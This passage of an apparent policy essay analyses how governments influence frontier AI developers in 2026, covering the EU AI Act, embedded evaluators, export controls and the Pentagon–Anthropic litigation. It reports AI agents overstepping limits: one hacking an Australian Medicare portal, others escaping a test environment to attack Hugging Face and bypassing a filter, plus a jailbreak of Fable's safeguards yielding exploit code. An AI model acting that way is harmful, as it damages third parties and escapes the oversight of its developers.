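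Some of the centre's weaknesses have little to do with developers. In May it had no permanent legal standing, so an administration could easily change it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the post of director after four days, and White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Even with full access from developers, a testing centre could be unable to speak freely about what it finds.

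Britain's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model is a point in favour of voluntary access. Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed governments, and Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners. In May 2026 the British institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, although the EU had a binding AI law and Britain did not. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. The comparison with Britain is a little unfair to the EU, because the Commission could not yet enforce the relevant part of its law.

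### The Commission's power to demand answers

The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" (risk of large-scale harm) must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the dangers, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these additional duties. Models on the market before the rules began to apply have a transitional period.

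Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and other information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, that is €1.2 billion, hundreds of times New York's maximum. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

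The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Commission's AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives a total of more than 30 recipients for both subjects, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. The Commission did not initially name the recipients, but cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

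The copyright requests show how a binding power can encourage voluntary cooperation. These legal demands went to the companies that stayed out of the informal talks, but not to those that joined. A regulator that makes cooperating easier than facing such demands may need to use compulsion only occasionally.

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Requesting information from a company does not mean the Commission has found that it broke the law, and the replies alone may not show whether it did. Officials have to decide whether a developer's description of its own safeguards is accurate, and for that they need access. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission has good reason to be careful,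 because a regulator that holds a dangerous model gives thieves another place to steal it from.

Europe's competition rules offer some evidence that fines can change how large technology firms behave. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. But anyone could see whether Google had complied. A heavy fine may work less well at improving how a developer monitors its unreleased models, because outsiders cannot easily check this.

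### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Evaluators with employee-like access could in principle do the work in the fifth row of the table, which can't be done through a published report or a short test before release.

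Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

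Anthropic then chose a more independent evaluator. In October it admitted six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and gave them laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute those removals. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

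OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and with Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, and Anthropic can ask for some removals |
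| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, who cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI attests to it or they can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
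| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He argues that the arrangement still falls well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what a regulator would most want an insider to do.

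Recent dismissals at OpenAI may also limit what evaluators learn. In October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

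The size of the evaluation team is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, though he would still rather have six evaluators than none. Six people who choose their questions well could find a serious problem, but they would be much less able to show that none exist.

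Embedded evaluators know more than outside testers but have less power than inspectors, because a developer that dislikes their findings can decline to renew the arrangement. The most informative evidence would be a report that Anthropic or OpenAI clearly did not want the public to read.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in June 2026 shows how much a government may not know. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending during an internal evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it hacked into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

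Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September.

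| Period | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 | OpenAI, by watching its agents, or Services Australia, by watching its portal |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | The Australian government |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He apologised and said it should have warned the government sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Good relations with the company had not brought an earlier warning. Australia's deputy prime minister met Altman in early September, about a week before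 the email, although Altman may not have known about the breach.

The agent had broken into the Australian government's computers, so better monitoring might have revealed an intruder without OpenAI's help. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But better monitoring might not have shown that the intruder was an AI agent acting against its developer's intentions, because that evidence was in OpenAI's records.

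Officials who knew about the breach did not always favour openness either. The agency's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement.

A duty to report incidents promptly would mainly have shortened the 29 days, not the previous 54, when OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened. It might also discourage developers from looking, since a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. A useful law would therefore also require monitoring. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI says it has since started monitoring training in real time and told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. These changes are a large improvement if they last.

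Checking old records is also expensive. In the week before Kwon appeared at the inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using its own models and about 7,000 processors. At that rate, the new centre at Binghamton University would run out of money in less than four months. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such breach of an Australian government website, but the committee had no practical way to repeat that search.

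Australia has since announced plans for tougher rules. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The recommendations did not create a duty or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), but the government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and punish companies that refuse evaluation or report too late (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties, which should make them less afraid to look for incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support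 mandatory reporting.

### Who paused training in 2026

Developers paused some of their most advanced training in 2026, and no government is known to have ordered them to. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*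 (2026).

The companies may still have had governments in mind. The Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August, and a developer that expected an investigation had a reason to show restraint. The firm would then be giving way to a state that had not yet asked for anything, which is the reverse of the influence Lindblom described and just as hard to observe. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to pause, since an agent that attacks other companies can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and damage to OpenAI's own systems.

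Whatever the motive, each developer decided what to stop and when it was safe enough to start again. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but no outside body had to agree. Regulators cannot confirm such a pause by satellite, because a data centre keeps using electricity while its chips serve customers or do other training.

An authority that wanted to order a pause would have had few laws it could use. The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market, but that does not stop its developer from training the next one in the United States. California's and New York's laws are mainly about transparency. Congress could give a regulator the power to halt training, but President Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and has shown no interest in such a law. The developers therefore control the pauses partly because of a political choice,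 as well as because they control the models. A pluralist could fairly point out that nobody has yet tried to impose a pause by law in the United States.

### Banks, drug makers and nuclear operators

Governments have long regulated companies that know more than their regulators do. A bank knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does, and a drug maker usually knows its new drug better than the officials who review it. But American drug makers cannot sell a new medicine until they have tested it on people and submitted the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors can read internal files. The survival of these systems suggests that law can be effective even when regulators depend on private knowledge.

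Licensing regimes work partly because the state controls something the firm needs. A nuclear operator that has built an expensive plant cannot sell electricity from it without a licence. It therefore has a reason to cooperate with inspectors, and the government does not need a friendly coalition to gain access. The firm also has to prove its case, so officials can refuse permission simply because they are unconvinced.

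Much of this could carry over to AI. A legislature could require developers to keep records, report incidents within days, pay for independent tests and admit inspectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law often regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Bank examiners, however, are there by law, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation because no legislature has required such an arrangement, although one could.

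Inspection has limits even in these industries, because officials with excellent access can still act too slowly. Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

The comparison is weakest where regulators depend on established science. Nuclear engineers can use known physics and decades of data to estimate how likely a cooling system is to fail, and a drug trial compares people who took the drug with people who did not. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described AI risk management as in its infancy and warned that it could easily take decades to mature. The tests available in 2026 remain unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very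 difficult to know whether results mean much outside the exact situation tested. Both the developer of a model and an inspector with full access to it could therefore be unable to tell whether it is safe. This weakens the case for relying on inspection, but it also means developers have less of an advantage over regulators than they may seem to.

Hadfield notes that regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it. They can buy access to a closed model over the internet, but they cannot examine its weights that way, and an unreleased model is not for sale. A law can give regulators access to the weights and to unreleased models, but it has to cover what the company keeps internally.

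Frontier AI also differs from drugs in when it needs to be checked. Drug regulators concentrate on the moment before a medicine reaches the public, because a drug in a locked laboratory threatens few people. The Medicare agent was an internal model still under evaluation when it reached a government computer on the other side of the world, so a check before release would have come too late. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since an operator needs permission before starting the reactor.

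Liability depends on someone noticing the harm and on a law that covers it. An AI agent's access to Medicare files had broken no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government wants to close this gap in the law, possibly with a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. That would make developers more careful about harms they expect others to trace to them, but it would have less effect on how they handle harms that only they could discover.

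Regulators also have more trouble inspecting developers abroad, though a large market can give them leverage. American officials inspect foreign factories that make drugs for the American market, and a manufacturer that refuses can lose the right to sell there. The EU could probably use access to its market in the same way to inspect developers in California. Australia's market is much smaller, so a developer that found an inspection too intrusive could withdraw, much as HSBC was able to defy the British government. The developer's AI agents could still reach Australian websites after it left.

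## What developers need from the state, and what the state buys from them

In Emerson's terms, developers also depend on states. A developer can leave one small market without much harm to itself, but it can't leave every country at once. Its data centres stand on land that some government controls, its chips cross borders, and it relies on courts and police to protect its property.

### Land, electricity and chips

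Local governments can stop a data centre by refusing permission to build it. In 2025 Microsoft asked the village of Caledonia, Wisconsin, to rezone land for one. Many residents objected, and in October the company dropped the plan and said it would look for another site in the area. Microsoft still had a far larger site in the same county. Caledonia could not have used its zoning power to make Microsoft test a model more carefully, because the company had so little need for the plot.

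Electricity is harder to replace. Amazon wanted to draw more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for a data centre beside it. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement to raise the supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. Other utilities had complained that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. In June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner announced an expanded deal for 1,920 megawatts, under which the power would eventually travel through the grid. The regulators changed how Amazon bought its electricity without losing the investment.

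Texas went further in August 2026 and paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause has little effect on a site that is already connected, such as OpenAI's at Abilene, but it can delay the next one. Delay sets a developer back because the computing power of the largest data centres doubles every seven months. A developer can wait, build in another state or generate its own electricity. The Abilene site was designed with a gas plant of about 360 megawatts, but that is less than half of what its computers can draw, and a gas plant also needs a state permit.

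A simple theory of structural power does not easily explain the Texas pause, since few American states have courted data centres so eagerly. Lindblom would expect officials to be reluctant to turn investment away. But elected officials also fear voters, who blame them for blackouts and high bills, and Texans have not forgotten the deadly blackouts of February 2021.

The American government also controls chip exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with links between chips slow enough to fall outside the rule. A year later the department extended the rule to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

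DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote its software to send less traffic over the slow links between chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. US export controls made DeepSeek's work harder, and it found ways around some of the difficulty, but they did not make the company do anything the US government wanted.

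The US government has also sold exemptions from its export controls. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that August to license them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent. American companies also need licences when they build data centres in certain countries, as Microsoft did in the United Arab Emirates. Export controls can also help American developers. Anthropic has campaigned for strict ones, which hold back its Chinese rivals, while Nvidia has campaigned against them because it loses customers.

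### Courts, thieves and markets

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing under very large contracts, which would be worth little if no court would enforce them. Courts also enforce other people's property rights against developers. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Facing a trial over potentially enormous damages, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors who sued could get this result without Anthropic's goodwill because the court could make the company hand over evidence of where its books had come from.

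Developers also need the state to protect them against theft. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Google could investigate its employee, but only the state could search his home or send him to prison. No company can match the resources of a foreign intelligence service.

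The American government gets surprisingly little leverage from protecting developers, because a state gains bargaining power from a service only if it is willing to withhold it. The government could threaten to stop protecting a developer that refused to cooperate, but the threat would not be very believable, because the government has its own reasons to keep that developer's model weights away from China.

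States can withhold access to their markets more easily. In January 2026 users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Within days the company restricted the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing, and both countries later restored access. Neither country is a major source of revenue for an American developer. They may have succeeded because many other governments, including California's, were complaining at the same time. Emerson thought this kind of combination could help a weaker party. Anyone could test whether the company had kept its word, which also helped.

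### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government's most dramatic use of its power over a frontier developer came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Neither version was available three days later.

The US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and those living in the United States. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After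 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. A law firm's note on Mondaq calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Amodei complied with the order within hours. This is close to the hypothetical order to withdraw a model, and it went much as a pluralist would expect. A company worth nearly a trillion dollars obeyed a simple command from its home state, although it thought the command was wrong.

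The government had less control over the knowledge behind the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of the problem from the researchers' report. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing and also develops its own AI models. In Emerson's terms, the state had found another source for something it might otherwise have needed from the developer, but that source was also a private company.

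It is much harder to say whether the order was justified. Anthropic, an interested party, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, and that the government's own testers at CAISI considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. A senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

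On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

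Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. By the company's figures, the classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised officials resources that regulators usually lack: earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the government's own tests and research.

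The order does not account for all of this. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It also had other reasons to settle. Bove points out that the company had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like the risk that officials could turn off its products at any moment.

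The order's weakness was that nobody could predict the next one. Paubox reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the resolution good news but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A letter that arrives on a Friday afternoon without a detailed explanation is much harder for a developer to prepare for than a published test.

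### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

Governments also influence developers by buying from them, though the direct revenue can be small. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to American federal agencies for a dollar. They presumably hoped officials would come to rely on the products and that government use would reassure other customers.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

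The department's version of Claude had a looser usage policy than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace these limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

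These limits existed only in writing, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Department officials wanted legal permission to use the model as they saw fit, without having to ask a supplier for exceptions. One of them later said Anthropic had proposed in a meeting that the department could call it to request an exception in real time. He took this as a demand for a role in military decisions.

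On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other.

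Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

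Agencies began cutting off Claude on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not know how much it relied on the model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it, and the courts reached opposite results.

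| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
| Early ruling | Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | Judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
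| Finding on motive | Mainly to punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Practical effect | Blocks the wider ban on Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair process. She emphasised that the department remained free to choose another supplier, but held that it had no right to punish the company across the economy.

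Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court in Washington reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude when training it, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear restrictions that would stop the model from performing authorised work. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the legal test was what a supplier does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority distinguished Judge Lin's ruling because the two laws define the risk differently. The Pentagon had skipped required procedures under this law as well, but the majority called the error harmless.

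Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. This seems a strong objection, because Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what a product will fail to do. But some evidence supports Katsas's worry too. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and nobody there is known to have suspected malice.

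On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

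The dispute was still open going into December 2026. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Other agencies could use it, and military contractors could deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that, according to a government lawyer, the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September.

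### Who needed whom

On one reading, the dispute shows that the state depends little on any single developer. Hegseth said he had other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei complained to his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". One of Anthropic's partners also replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. If every developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or go without a frontier model. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they acted in a personal capacity and could not commit their companies.

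Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, whereas its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Most of the loss would therefore have come from other customers that needed to keep the government's business. Few private buyers can put such strong pressure on a supplier through its other customers. Judge Lin blocked this part of the punishment.

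The other reading is that the government needed Anthropic more than it admitted. Officials would hardly have considered declaring Claude essential to national security if they could easily do without it, and they allowed six months for its removal. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further collaboration with the company.

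Both readings are partly right, because the government needed two different products. Several companies sold a general assistant that could replace Claude, though switching would take time and effort. In the spring of 2026, however, officials who wanted a model to find weaknesses in software had few alternatives to Anthropic, which claimed to have no equal at the task. This lead may last only months. The state could stop depending on Anthropic once a rival caught up, but it would still depend on the small group of frontier developers.

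Supporters of the administration object to treating this as an ordinary bargain. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a conservative policy institute, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a reasonable view of who should make military decisions, and it supports changing suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. It gives much less support to cutting Anthropic off from customers with no connection to the military.

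### Punishing a firm and getting its help

The government damaged Anthropic but did not get what it had asked for, which was Claude without contractual limits. In Stone's terms, a state can have a great deal of "power over" a firm and still lack the "power to" do something that requires the firm's willing work.

The government's lawyers argued in court that even if Anthropic accepted every contract term, it might secretly train a future model to reflect its own moral judgements. Judge Lin took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have saved the company. The argument also implies that officials did not think they could force Anthropic to be a reliable supplier. The Defense Production Act might have compelled the company to hand over an existing model, but it would have been much less useful for getting researchers to improve the next model at a task they thought was dangerous.

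The government obtained far more from Anthropic in the Fable case than in the Pentagon dispute. In the Fable case, it asked for stronger safeguards and earlier testing, both of which the company already favoured in principle, and it could offer something valuable in return by lifting the controls. In the Pentagon dispute, it demanded that Anthropic abandon limits the company considered part of its reason for existing. The punishment was severe in both cases. The main difference was how much Anthropic objected to the demands.

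Punishing one firm can also change how others behave. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Some suppliers might therefore accept the "all lawful uses" clause without argument, giving the Pentagon the cooperation it didn't get from Anthropic. Others might decide that selling to the military is too risky. Contracts signed in the next few years should show which effect is stronger.

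### Home states, host states and the rest

The United States could do all this because it is Anthropic's home state. The table gives a rough judgement of what different governments can reach when dealing with an American developer.

| What the developer needs | United States | European Union and its members | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | Most of its computing | European sites only | Australian sites only |
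| Advanced chips | Export licences for many countries | Little direct control over finished chips | Almost none |
| Staff and executives | Most of them | Local offices | Local offices |
| Customers | A very large market | A large market | A small market |
| Public orders | Very large, especially for defence | Large in total, but split among many governments | Modest |
| Protection from foreign spies | Most of it | Some, for local sites | Some, for local sites |

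The European Union's main lever over developers is access to its market, where it can fine them and withdraw their models. The market is large enough for this to matter to almost any developer. But the EU cannot easily regulate a model that a company trains in Texas and never sells in Europe.

Britain is unusual because it is a medium-sized host for OpenAI and Anthropic but the home of Google DeepMind, whose London headquarters puts many of its researchers and executives under British jurisdiction. Google could move some of them abroad, though many would probably change jobs rather than leave the country. Britain has so far relied more on friendly relations with developers than on this legal power.

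A few other countries control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. ASML has never shipped one of its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew an export licence that expired in 2019. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could each badly hurt American developers by restricting exports, but they have little reason to try because both rely on the United States for their security. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy that developers want, but its data centres need American chips, which gives Washington a say in what happens there.

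Many states have none of these advantages. A poor country with few paying customers and no large data centres can block a chatbot, but its own citizens would lose more than the developer. It can gain some influence by joining with its neighbours, as Emerson's theory suggests, or by adopting rules that a larger market already enforces. It would still depend on other governments to deal with the risks from models trained and run elsewhere.

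### Whether China still needs private developers

China's experience can help show whether a state still needs its companies' cooperation when it has much stronger control over them than democracies do. It cannot answer the broader question of whether Stone was right about democracies, because China is outside the scope of regime theory.

Chinese officials can give orders that American officials could not. In 2020 they halted the share offering of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and the next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, then about $2.8 billion. Since August 2023 developers of chatbots for the general public have had to pass a security assessment before release, and Baidu and others waited for approval. DeepSeek has reportedly kept some employees' passports to stop them from travelling abroad. A Chinese company in Anthropic's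 position would have little chance of beating the military in court.

Even so, private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have built many of the best Chinese models. Public universities trained many of their engineers, and state funds have invested in some developers. The government also became friendlier to technology companies after its crackdown. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading businesspeople, including Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and promised to support private firms. Block might have predicted something like this, since even an unelected government wants tax revenue and jobs. Rivalry with the United States is another likely reason.

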